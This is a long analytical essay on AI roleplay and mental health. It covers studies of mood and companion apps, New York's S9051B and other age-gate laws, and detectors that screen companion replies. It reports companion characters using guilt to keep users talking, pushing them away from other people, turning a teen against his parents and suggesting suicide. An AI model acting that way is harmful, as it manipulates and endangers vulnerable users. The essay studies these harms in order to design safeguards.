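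Experiments with Cyberball, the computer game of catch, suggest a similar delay in recovery. In *Dull to Social Acceptance Rather than Sensitivity to Social Ostracism* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017), 27 patients with depression and 23 healthy people played with what they believed were two strangers online. Exclusion hurt both groups about equally. Ten minutes later, the healthy players' self-esteem and sense of control had recovered, while the patients' had not clearly improved. But the patients had already scored lower on both measures when the other players included them, so exclusion had lowered their scores less and they had less to recover.

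*Response to unexpected social inclusion* cites two studies by other researchers in which patients with chronic depression had a stronger initial reaction to exclusion than healthy players. Perhaps long-lasting depression differs from a single episode in this respect. Also, participants in all of these experiments were rejected without being given a reason. A character who explains at length why the deckhand deserves to be left behind gives the user more to brood on.

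### Films about suicide

In *Suicide in Films*, Till and Niederkrotenthaler showed 154 Austrian viewers who were not suicidal a film about suicide, a censored version of it, or a drama without a suicide. Viewers felt sadder and tenser afterwards, but also more satisfied with their own lives, and their suicidality fell. The three films had much the same effect, so censoring the suicide film did not noticeably protect anyone. Viewers who identified more with the main character had worse outcomes.

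Some of the same researchers then looked at viewers who were closer to being at risk. In Vienna in 2012, they randomly assigned 95 adults to watch one of three Hollywood films. In *'Night, Mother*, a woman tells her mother that she is going to end her life, and then does so. The hero of *A Single Man* plans suicide, falls in love, recovers and then dies of a heart attack. The hero of *Elizabethtown* also plans suicide, but recovers and lives.

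Viewers rated 48 reasons for staying alive before and after the film, and the researchers turned the ratings into a score, where a higher score means weaker reasons. They then split the viewers into two groups at the middle of the starting scores.

| Film | Viewers with lower starting scores | Viewers with higher starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| *'Night, Mother* | 57.3 before, 56.4 after | 97.2 before, 103.9 after |
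| *A Single Man* | 49.0 before, 51.7 after | 96.7 before, 101.0 after |
| *Elizabethtown* | 49.4 before, 52.4 after | 96.7 before, 95.5 after |

The only statistically significant change in score was a rise of 6.7 points among the higher-scoring viewers of *'Night, Mother*. The lower-scoring viewers became significantly sadder, but the higher-scoring viewers did not. If this pattern holds in roleplay, a safeguard that relies on detecting a drop in mood could miss the users who most need it.

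Judging by the averages, that rise came from only 11 of the film's 31 viewers, those in the higher-scoring half. Scores rose almost as much, by 4.4 points, among the higher-scoring viewers of *A Single Man*, and an overall test found no reliable difference between the three films in their effect on suicidality. However, people who score high on a questionnaire usually score a little lower the next time, so a rise among them is more notable than it would be in a group chosen at random. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored above 106, for good reasons, so the people at greatest risk took no part.

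Identifying with a character may explain part of the result. Viewers with weaker reasons for living identified more with the heroine of *'Night, Mother*, and those who had weaker reasons for living and also identified more with her showed the largest rise. Roleplayers often write characters who resemble them, and might identify with those characters more closely than with anyone in a film.

A story about despair isn't always harmful. Higher-scoring viewers of *Elizabethtown* were more satisfied with their lives afterwards, and other studies have linked stories about people who overcome a suicidal crisis with a short-term fall in suicides. However, a reviewer can check a film's fixed ending beforehand, while a roleplayer may log off before the story moves past despair.

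There is little good evidence about how fiction affects suicide deaths, as opposed to questionnaire scores. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* rated only two studies with suicide as the outcome as reasonably sound, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*, whose effect is still disputed.

### A week of roleplay and a week without it

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of mood and actual AI roleplay. It began with interviews of 16 adults in Australia who used companion apps. One woman chose a character to match her mood when she felt down. Another wanted to vent, but her character's replies grew harsher and fuelled her anger. The replies stayed "in my head", she said, and she became blunter with people who crossed a line. A man felt comforted while he chatted, then felt bad when he noticed that he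 would rather talk to the character than to people.

For the main study, the researchers built their own site with versions of 500 popular Character.AI characters. They used GPT-5 to write the characters' backstories and typical scenes, and GPT-4.1 to produce the replies. They recruited 102 adults who had used AI character apps before. For seven days, each participant chatted with a chosen character for about ten minutes a day and picked an emoji to show their mood at the start of the chat, after five minutes and after ten. Participants then spent a week without the site. They filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms, at the start of the study and at the end of each week.

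The site recorded 17,305 exchanges, each a user's message and the character's reply. The researchers ran these through OpenAI's moderation software, which flags violence, harassment, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and two researchers checked the flagged cases. The team also used software to sort the participants into four profiles by their starting scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

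| Profile at the start | People | Mood within a session | Depression score in the week of roleplay | Depression score in the week without | Exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (low on all three) | 57 | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | 24.1% |
| Anxiety-dominant (high social anxiety, low depression) | 12 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | 6.0% |
| Mild distress (lonely and anxious, moderate depression) | 10 | Rose most steadily | Fell | Reported to rise | 11.2% |
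| Comorbid risk (high on all three) | 23 | Rose | Fell | No clear change | 8.8% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that roleplay can bring short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration. The evidence for relief within a session is fairly good, although people commonly cheer up during ten minutes of entertainment. The evidence for deterioration is much weaker than Deng and colleagues suggest.

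The finding depends mainly on the ten people with mild distress, whose depression scores reportedly rose again in the second week. The paper reports a Z statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of .040 for this rise, which would make it statistically significant. But a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about .29, which is not significant. The paper's table of daily moods pairs a Z of 1.04 with a p-value of .296.

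The mistake is probably in the p-value. The paper also reports tau, the strength of each trend, and in this group's two other results Z is about 6.1 times tau. For the reported rise, tau is 0.174, which gives a Z of about 1.07, close to the printed Z. A rise this small could easily be chance. Both distressed groups also still scored below their starting levels at the end of the second week, and those differences were significant.

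That doesn't show that roleplay relieved anyone's depression either. The researchers put people in the distressed groups partly because their depression scores were high on the first day. Some of them had probably filled in the questionnaire in an unusually bad week and would have scored lower a week later anyway. The study had no comparison group, such as people who spent the same ten minutes a day on crosswords, to show how much of the fall to expect without roleplay. If some participants kept using their usual companion apps in the second week, it was not really a week without roleplay.

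The study is also weaker evidence about depression than its group names suggest, because the researchers excluded people with a previous diagnosis or a serious current condition. Participants in the distressed groups had high questionnaire scores and were well enough to take part.

In the anxiety-dominant group, daily mood fell between the first day and the sixth. This is the study's best sign of a decline, but the researchers looked at many overlapping stretches of the week, and the fall was no longer significant over all seven days (p = .071).

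### What the flagged lines show

The healthiest group had by far the most flagged content but showed no clear change in depression. This fits the earlier hypothetical example of horror players, who saw many harmful lines and came to little harm. Nearly all of the healthiest group's flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment, and a few people who liked battle scenes could account for a large share of them.

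A flag from the software is also weak evidence that anyone read something hurtful. The published example of harassment is a friendly chat with a Spider-Man character in which the user calls rich people "fat cats". The software flags the user's words as well as the character's, and it does not distinguish insults to the user from insults to a fictional character.

The order was different for self-harm, which the software flagged in 0.65% of the comorbid-risk group's exchanges (26 exchanges among 23 people) and 0.39% of the healthy group's (36 among 57). A single long scene could produce several of these flags, so the difference may mean little. But it is a reason not to add the categories together, since the total would make the most distressed users look safer than the healthy ones.

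In one of these exchanges, a user from the comorbid-risk group asked an AI playing Walter White, the drug maker in the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die than go to prison. The character chose death. The answer is faithful to the series, and the user's mood did not change, but someone thinking about their own life could ask the same question.

Deng and colleagues also compared types of character, which bears more directly on insults. Hostile or challenging characters were associated with better mood in every group, though the rise in the comorbid-risk group was modest and not quite significant. This counts against the simple prediction that hostile characters hurt people who feel low. However, participants chose these characters, and many may have enjoyed beating them in an argument. The study also did not distinguish between a villain who threatens a city and one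 who tells the user, "Nobody likes you."

Romantic characters had the worst results among the most distressed users, whose mood fell by 0.12 points on the emoji scale. This change was also not statistically significant, and splitting such small groups by type of character leaves few people in each. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in Reddit posts about companions. Posts about romantic partners more often described strong attachment, while posts about coaches and guardians more often described disruption to everyday life. Since mentors reliably lifted mood in the Australian study, a character's effect on mood within ten minutes may be a poor guide to its effects over months. The Reddit evidence is weak, though, because software inferred the harms from what people chose to post.

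The Australian researchers argue from their results for safeguards that track how a user's conversations change over time. The irregular pattern of flags in the distressed groups is weak evidence for this, since percentages from ten or twelve people vary more from day to day than percentages from 57.

### Does companionship lower mood, or low mood lead to companionship?

Surveys often find that people who rely on AI for company feel worse than people who don't. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, and they reported lower well-being than the rest, especially if they used the app intensively or confided a lot in it. Intensive use in general went with higher well-being, so heavy roleplay use isn't in itself a sign of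 trouble.

People's stated reasons for using a chatbot don't fully describe how they use it. Nearly half of those who had not chosen companionship still described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". The survey measured well-being, including loneliness and mood, only once and did not measure depression.

A single survey can't show whether AI companions made these users unhappy. Suppose that companions have no effect on anyone, and that 200 people in a town of 1,000 have depression. Half of those 200 use a companion, as do a fifth of everyone else. Then 100 of the 260 users have depression (38%), compared with 100 of the 740 non-users (14%). Users would be nearly three times as likely to have depression, only because people with depression were more likely to use a companion.

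Some of this probably happens in real life. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship and told it more about themselves. But Zhang and colleagues found no sign that chatbot companionship made up for having few friends, which was linked to lower well-being whether or not people used chatbots this way.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. Using a companion app could lower mood in this way, but people also often withdraw from their friends as they become depressed, and some may turn to an AI companion because they have already withdrawn.

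Trials avoid this difficulty by randomly assigning who uses a companion. The Princeton trial's early results showed no social harm, and its full results now appear in Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). Among its 183 participants, three weeks with Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with word games, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, and the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later.

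The trial is better evidence than the surveys that a few weeks with an AI companion do not make the average new user lonelier. It is much less informative about people with depression, because the researchers did not select participants for depression, and the average change can be zero even if some people felt better and others felt worse. Participants also talked to a generally friendly companion, so the trial did not test what happens when a character becomes hostile to the user.

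Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots improved people's mood for a short time and reduced loneliness, and others in which chatbots designed for psychological support had good results. A rule that kept everyone with depression away from AI characters would remove that help along with the risk, and would leave some of those people with nobody to talk to late at night.

Depression affects how much harm a cruel line does, even if it leads people to AI companions and companions never cause it. It would draw the people who take such lines most to heart into conversations where a character may write one, and they would already have confided what they dislike about themselves.

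## Age gates: whom they stop and whom they miss

An age gate checks only age, so it does nothing to protect a forty-year-old with depression. Legislators still favor age gates. On 28 October 2026, New York governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, a law that requires companies to check users' ages before offering many of the features AI roleplay depends on. Whether the law protects the most vulnerable users depends on how well companies can tell who is under 18 and how closely being under 18 matches being vulnerable.

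### How a company finds out someone's age

The cheapest way to check age is to ask users for their birth date, but a child can enter a false one. Under S9051B's interim rules, a company may accept a user's stated age only if the user says they are a minor.

There are three main alternatives, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's guide to the age-check rules that New York's attorney general issued in July 2026 for social media feeds:

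- Verification compares the user with a passport, a driving licence or an official record.
- Estimation guesses an age from a selfie, a short video or a recording of the user's voice.
- Inference works from other information, such as the user's activity on the platform or records linked to a validated email address or phone number.

Identity documents are the most direct evidence of age, but they link a name to the account. That is a serious privacy risk on a roleplay app, which may hold a record of someone's sexual fantasies and suicidal thoughts. Age estimation doesn't require a name, but it does require a face or a voice. Age inference may require nothing new from the user, but the company has to analyze the data it already holds. Roleplay makes this harder because users write in character, so a forty-year-old playing a schoolboy writes like a schoolboy and a fourteen-year-old playing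 a general may sound middle-aged.

None of these methods is exact. KGI (2025), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, warned New York about high error rates for some of them. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* reports that under the state's final rules, an approved method may mistake no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, but up to 15% of 17-year-olds. An outside tester must certify each method every year. These limits don't count people who refuse the check or get an unclear result, and they are maximums, so a good method may have lower error rates.

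The limits are looser near 18 because that is where guesses go wrong. Suppose a program's age estimates have a standard deviation of two years around people's true ages, an invented figure. If it lets in everyone it judges to be 18 or over, it lets in about 31% of people who have just turned 17. To get that below 15%, the company would have to raise the cutoff to an estimated age of about 19.1. It would then turn away about 71% of people who have just turned 18 and a third of those who have just turned 20. They would have to prove their age another way, probably with a document, so most of the loss of privacy would fall on young adults.

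### A check on a million users

On a service with a million users, 10% of them minors, a check that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would stop 90,000 minors and miss 10,000. It would also restrict 45,000 adults, a third of everyone it restricts. Some of those adults will show a passport and carry on, and others will give up or go elsewhere.

The remaining 855,000 adults pass. If 8% of adults on the service have depression (again an invented figure) and the check misjudges their age as often as it does other adults', 68,400 people with depression get through with no added protection. A more accurate check would let slightly more of them through, and a perfect one would let through all 72,000, because adults are protected only when the check mistakes them for children.

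The 10,000 missed minors are probably not a random sample of minors. The next table applies New York's limits to an invented mix of ages and assumes the check performs no better than those limits require.

| Age | Minors on the service | Highest share the check may pass as adults | Minors who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 14 and 15 | 30,000 | 2% | 600 |
| 16 | 30,000 | 8% | 2,400 |
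| 17 | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 |

About nine in ten of the 7,600 minors who get through are 16 or 17. If susceptibility falls steadily with age, they are the least worrying minors to let through. But the evidence on children gives some reason to doubt this pattern. If it doesn't hold, the loose limits for older teenagers reflect the technology's shortcomings and are little guide to who is safe.

Children can also get round a check by having an older brother take it for them. Approved methods must detect at least 98% of attempts to get round them, but testers can only try the tricks they have thought of. A check at sign-up also won't catch a child who later uses a parent's account.

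### What New York's law requires

S9051B, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes far more than companion apps. The bill exempts customer-service bots; tools for research, technical help and efficiency; and a business's internal systems. Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling on whether general-purpose chatbots are covered, but ChatGPT seems unlikely to qualify for an exemption.

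The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. A company may not offer a minor a chatbot designed so that, at any point in a conversation, it does one of these things:

1. Suggests that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions.
2. States or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them.
3. Presents its output as its personal opinions, or makes emotional appeals.
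4. Flatters the user or is sycophantic.
5. Raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what they wrote.
6. Uses information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago.
7. Deceives minors about being a machine that cannot feel.
8. Simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general names in regulations.
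9. Endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or the illegal use or abuse of alcohol and other drugs.
10. Encourages the user to keep the conversations secret, to withdraw from people, or not to seek help from professionals or suitable adults.
11. Puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails.
12. Produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

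The company must treat a user whose age it hasn't checked as a minor. It may offer the twelve features only if it has used an approved method and has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. A company that checks and unknowingly lets a 17-year-old through has not broken the law, but one that offers the features without checking has, even if all its users are adults. The law's two standards, actual knowledge for minors and an age check for everybody, are compatible only because the company bears the burden of any doubt about a user's age. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that the two standards conflicted in an earlier version.

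The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The text doesn't define how to count violations. If each unchecked user counted as a violation, a thousand such users could cost a company $25 million. Bot Mutiny found no provision that would let users sue.

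The interim rules require companies to offer at least two ways to check age, one of which must either avoid government documents or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies may use the information only for the check and must delete it immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects to the feed rules, arguing that screening out minors means collecting data from everyone.

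EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, proposed collecting less data under those rules by turning the risky features off by default and checking the ages only of users who ask to turn them on. S9051B appears to allow this. Most users of a general assistant could then avoid an age check, since they want help with tasks like spreadsheets and don't care whether the assistant has feelings. Almost everyone on a roleplay app would still be checked, because they came for those features.

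The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the detailed age-check rules it borrows from the state's social media law follow on 25 January. NetChoice sued on 23 November to stop the state from enforcing the social media law (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January*, 2026). If a court blocked those rules, companies would presumably fall back on S9051B's interim standard, which requires a "reasonable" method but sets no error limits.

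### What is left of a roleplay

S9051B restricts chatbot features for minors but does not ban minors from using chatbots. For AI roleplay, the restrictions come close to a ban because the first item on the bill's list includes fictional characters. The list would cover a pirate captain, who is a fictional human with authority over the deckhand, and a talking tiger, which is alive. A company that wanted to keep offering roleplay to minors would be left with something like a robot that has no feelings or opinions and never praises the player.

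Yet the list doesn't include insults or violence. The company might have complied with every item even if that robot called a fifteen-year-old's deckhand a coward. A court could treat the insult as a personal opinion, but then it might have to treat a writing tutor's "I think your second paragraph is stronger" the same way. In the Texas complaint, some of the lines characters used to turn J.F. against his parents urged neither self-harm nor secrecy. The law would have covered those characters mainly because they seemed human.

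The village healer who says "Throw out those tablets" comes closer to a feature the law lists, since she may be discouraging the user from seeking professional help. Of the harmful statements, the law best covers claims to be real or to suffer.

The sixth item could itself cause harm. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he feels meaningless, and on Tuesday his character sets off to join a dead queen. Monday's message is the best clue to what Tuesday's scene means. Read literally, the law forbids the chatbot to use that message, because it concerns the boy's mental health and comes from an earlier session. It makes sense to ban chatbots from using what people confide to deepen their attachment, but the legislators could have made an exception for safety.

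James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. Under the flattery category, for example, a cautious company may cut praise for a child who has finally understood fractions, even though such praise isn't obviously flattery.

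How much young people lose from that caution depends on what they would otherwise get from chatbots. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The law still allows a chatbot to answer directly when a teenager brings up a bad day. But a company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation may prefer to shut minors out, and the law does not require it to keep serving them.

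### California, Australia and Congress

California began with a much lighter law. SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person would think otherwise. If it knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them, and at least every three hours of a continuing conversation it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing known minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt that such reminders help, but the bigger weakness is that they are required only for users the company knows are minors. A company that never asks users' ages may never have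 to remind anyone, whereas in New York it would break the law by not checking.

SB 243 is stronger than S9051B in two respects. First, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Second, its crisis protocol covers all users. A company may not run a companion chatbot unless it has a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

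California also exempts video-game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. New York has no such exemption. The fortune-teller character in Epic Games' guide could probably still tell fortunes to children in California, but in New York players would need an age check.

In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Most of the experts Yu and colleagues interviewed would have accepted alerts for a crisis like that. OpenAI supported the law. According to a California Legislature committee's analysis, an earlier version let companies either check ages or apply a set of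 child protections to everyone. A company could therefore have avoided collecting passports by making its product safer for adults too.

California has also come close to a ban. According to a California Assembly analysis, AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexual exchanges. Almost any language model is foreseeably capable of these, so few companions would have been allowed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide, but it had not passed as of a June 2026 TechTimes article.

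Australia's codes, in force since 9 March 2026, concentrate on harmful material, such as sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. A roleplay character that produces no such material is therefore much less of a problem there than in New York. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age sets no age limit.

### What companies have done

Character.AI went further than California's law required when it barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. It offered them more structured activities instead, such as guided stories in which they choose what happens next. These activities keep some of the fiction but give a character fewer chances to improvise something cruel.

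In January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as account age and the times of day they are active. Users it thinks are minors can still use ChatGPT, but with some content restricted. Adults it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie. But night-shift workers and students may be active at the same hours as teenagers, and a company that relies on such signals has to keep monitoring all its users.

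To learn whether Character.AI's age restriction protected anyone, researchers would have to follow the teenagers who lost access, because the number of known minors on the app would fall whether they stopped roleplaying, lied about their age or moved to another service. Moving is easy, and many of the roughly one in ten teenagers who have tried AI roleplay may have used a general assistant for it. Suppose a third of the blocked teenagers moved to an app whose characters wrote four times as many harmful lines, and the rest stopped roleplaying. As a group, they would see a third more harmful lines than before, although most of them would see none.

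Suddenly barring minors can also hurt them. Some adults grieved when Replika changed and when Soulmate closed, and one young Reddit user had a panic attack when a site merely went down. A company that cuts minors off from characters should probably expect a few of them to take it very badly, and could give them time to say goodbye.

### A line at eighteen

An age gate at 18 treats eight-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds alike, but the research gives little reason to think they need the same protection. Most eight-year-olds know that the pirates in a roleplay are invented, but may still believe what a character says about itself. Seventeen-year-olds, like nineteen-year-olds, are more likely to be hurt through closeness, shame or a romance that goes wrong. Nothing in the experiments on fiction, robots or chatbots suggests that susceptibility drops sharply at 18.

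An age gate could use a different cutoff or allow parental consent. California's new social media law restricts addictive features for users under 16, and New York's rules on addictive feeds let parents consent for a minor. S9051B has no such exception, so a New York parent may allow a sixteen-year-old to use an addictive feed but not to roleplay with an AI character. Several of the adults Yu and colleagues interviewed would have wanted that choice.

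Finer age bands would match the evidence better, but companies would struggle to apply them. The hypothetical age-estimation program described earlier would estimate that about 16% of children who had just turned 12 were 14 or older, and few twelve-year-olds carry identification. Film-style ratings that parents apply at home avoid this problem, but only if the parents know about the app. In the Australian survey, fewer than half of parents whose children had used a companion app knew about it.

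Supporters of a strict age cutoff can reply that it doesn't have to match susceptibility exactly, because a rule that officials can enforce is better than a more accurate one that they can't. An attorney general can prove that a company let people in without checking their ages much more easily than she can prove that it should have noticed how lonely one of them was. This argument is correct but incomplete. In S9051B, for example, lawyers would have far more room to dispute the meaning of "flattery" than of "under eighteen".

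Barring all minors from AI roleplay is easier to enforce than limiting particular features, but it also takes the most away from them. A seventeen-year-old would lose his comic space opera, and a teenager trying out new pronouns in a chat would lose a place to practise. A ban is easiest to defend for the youngest children, who may not understand a disclaimer and have the fewest ways around the ban. For sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, limits on sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and characters' pleas not to log off would still allow most of the fiction.

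Some of those limits don't need an age cutoff. S9051B does not stop a company from offering a verified adult a character who endorses suicide. New York's earlier companion law, which is still in force, requires a safety protocol when a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025). But that protocol responds to what the user says, and in the case of Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old who would have passed any age check, the companion suggested suicide.

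## Safeguards that adapt to the user: detection, errors and stereotypes

An adaptive safeguard, which responds to signs of risk, could protect a forty-year-old with depression whom an age gate would let through. But it has to judge the user's state of mind repeatedly, often from lines they wrote for a fictional character, whereas an age check only has to establish the user's age, usually once.

### From a worrying line to the next scene

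Suppose a man has played a deckhand every evening for a month, and tonight the deckhand says he would be better off at the bottom of the sea. An adaptive safeguard would handle this in four steps:

1. Something sets the safeguard off. It may be the line about the sea, or something the man disclosed earlier, such as a diagnosis. It may also be a trend over many sessions, such as playing later each night in stories where the deckhand always dies.
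2. Software, often a second language model, estimates what the signal means. The line may express the man's own wish, or it may just suit a miserable sailor.
3. The app responds. The captain may turn kinder, or the ship may reach port, which pauses the story. The model may also drop the character and ask, "Is this about the deckhand, or about you?" It may offer the number of a crisis line.
4. The story resumes. If the man is fine, he will want his old captain back. A captain who stays gentle for weeks has ruined the story, but one who jeers again a minute later may undo the help. The company also has to decide how long to keep the alarm on record.

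Asking the man directly is useful because he knows the answer, though people who are thinking about suicide sometimes deny it.

A response that stays inside the story can still leave the user feeling worse. In the Australian roleplay study by Deng and colleagues, characters turned down explicit sexual requests with jokes or deflections, and users' moods sometimes fell afterwards. The mood of one user in the healthy group fell two points on the emoji scale.

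Some companies already adapt their safeguards when users show signs of distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes moving sensitive conversations to safer models, pointing people to crisis lines and suggesting breaks in long sessions. In a roleplay, switching models mid-scene could change a character's voice.

### Checking the character's words

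A company can avoid much of the guessing about users by checking what the character says. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a system in which a second language model reads each exchange and either lets it pass or adds a warning. SHIELD looks for problems that ordinary filters miss, such as a character using guilt to keep the user talking or encouraging the user to avoid other people.

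The researchers tested SHIELD on five models' replies to 100 invented prompts. One researcher, who had worked as a psychotherapist, judged 64 replies inappropriate and 433 appropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of the inappropriate replies and wrongly interrupted 22 of the appropriate ones. Cutting its instructions to just the names of the risks roughly halved the wrong interruptions but let many more bad replies through, a trade-off that every detector involves.

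These were single exchanges, but companions often give their first harmful reply later in a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models playing companions. One language model played users who pushed them towards harmful behaviour, and the ten included a second copy of that model. On average, 10% of conversations with one reply contained a harmful reply, compared with 28% of those with seven. In 84% of the seven-reply conversations that contained a harmful reply, the first one came after the companion's opening reply.

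Liao and colleagues then trained a detector on conversations cut off at the first harmful reply, to teach it where harm begins. It correctly classified 74% of test examples as safe or as one of 13 kinds of harm. The general-purpose detector they had started from classified only 47% correctly, even when given the same list of harms, and it correctly identified no cases of control, manipulation, infidelity or disregard for the user. The new detector was much better at recognising control but still poor at recognising disregard, which is worrying because a person with depression may take a dismissive remark to heart.

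Another language model labeled the test examples, and more than 60% of them were harmful, a far higher share than a company should expect in ordinary use.

Checking the character's words also can't catch a line that is harmless in most conversations. When the Daenerys character asked Sewell Setzer to come home, a detector that processed only that scene would have classified the request as ordinary romantic roleplay.

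### What Deng and colleagues propose

Deng and colleagues want to protect users at three points. Model makers and platforms would test models in many roles before people use them. At sign-up, users would choose from a list of reasons for coming, such as wanting a story or company, without answering questions about their mental health. During use, software would track how each person's conversations change.

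The app could use people's sign-up answers when it recommends characters. Someone who might be vulnerable would see more mentors and supportive friends, and fewer characters of riskier types. The researchers don't want companies to verify vulnerability the way they verify age, or to keep lasting psychological profiles, because both would require very sensitive information.

A question at sign-up is easy to add, and the user controls the answer. But users can easily give a misleading answer without meaning to. Many users in the Character.AI survey came mainly for reasons other than companionship but still called their chatbot something like a friend or partner. People's reasons also change, so a woman who signed up for space battles may want something else from the same character after a divorce.

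The study gives little support for hiding particular types of character. It suggests closer monitoring of people who prefer romantic or hostile characters, although neither type reliably lowered anyone's mood. Recommending characters is at least a mild measure, since users who want hostile ones can still search for them.

Tracking trends is a better proposal. Deng and colleagues would look at when flagged content first appears in a session, how long it continues and whether it returns. They would give more weight to self-harm than to frequent but ordinary violence, so one conversation about wanting to die could count for more than a dozen fight scenes. If the pattern worsened, the app could offer support as the user was leaving or soon afterwards. On average, the first flag came between about 13% and 46% of the way through a day's conversation, so a check at the start of each session would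 miss most flagged content.

Following trends would also show whether self-harm keeps coming up, which the experts Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted to know. But a trend takes time to appear, so this approach can't help someone who is already in crisis when they first open the app.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the condition it screens for is rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By contrast, 22.5% of the people in the Australian study (23 of 102) were in the group that scored high on depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

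Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the people who have the condition, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of those who don't. These are generous assumptions. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Condition in 0.07% of users | Condition in 22.5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| People who have it | 700 | 225,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 665 | 213,750 |
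| Missed | 35 | 11,250 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,993 | 7,750 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 6% | 97% |

Both columns use the same detector. In the left-hand column, unaffected people outnumber affected ones so heavily that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more alarms than correctly flagging 95% of those affected. For even half of its alarms there to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unaffected person in 1,500. OpenAI similarly compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease.

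False alarms also build up over time. If each unaffected user had a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, and the weeks were independent, about 41% of them would have at least one in a year. In practice the weeks wouldn't be independent, because the detector would keep flagging the same users, many of whom would be roleplayers who like writing tragedies.

Neither percentage is a firm estimate for roleplay apps. The 0.07% refers to signs in conversations with a general assistant, and the company warns that it is hard to measure. The 22.5% describes a cluster of questionnaire scores among volunteers, not a diagnosis, and the study excluded people with serious current conditions.

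In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for suicidal thoughts and self-harm on real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes it. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The software had flagged all six, along with five others. Although its specificity was 99.2%, only six of its 11 alarms were correct. Six cases are too few to show that it catches nearly everyone, and the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

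The detector in that comparison was a tool for auditing conversations afterwards. Ash's live classifier did worse. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had still given crisis information in 77 of these. A chatbot's own responses can therefore make up for cases the classifier misses, but Ash was trained to be supportive, whereas playing a cruel captain requires a model to stay cruel.

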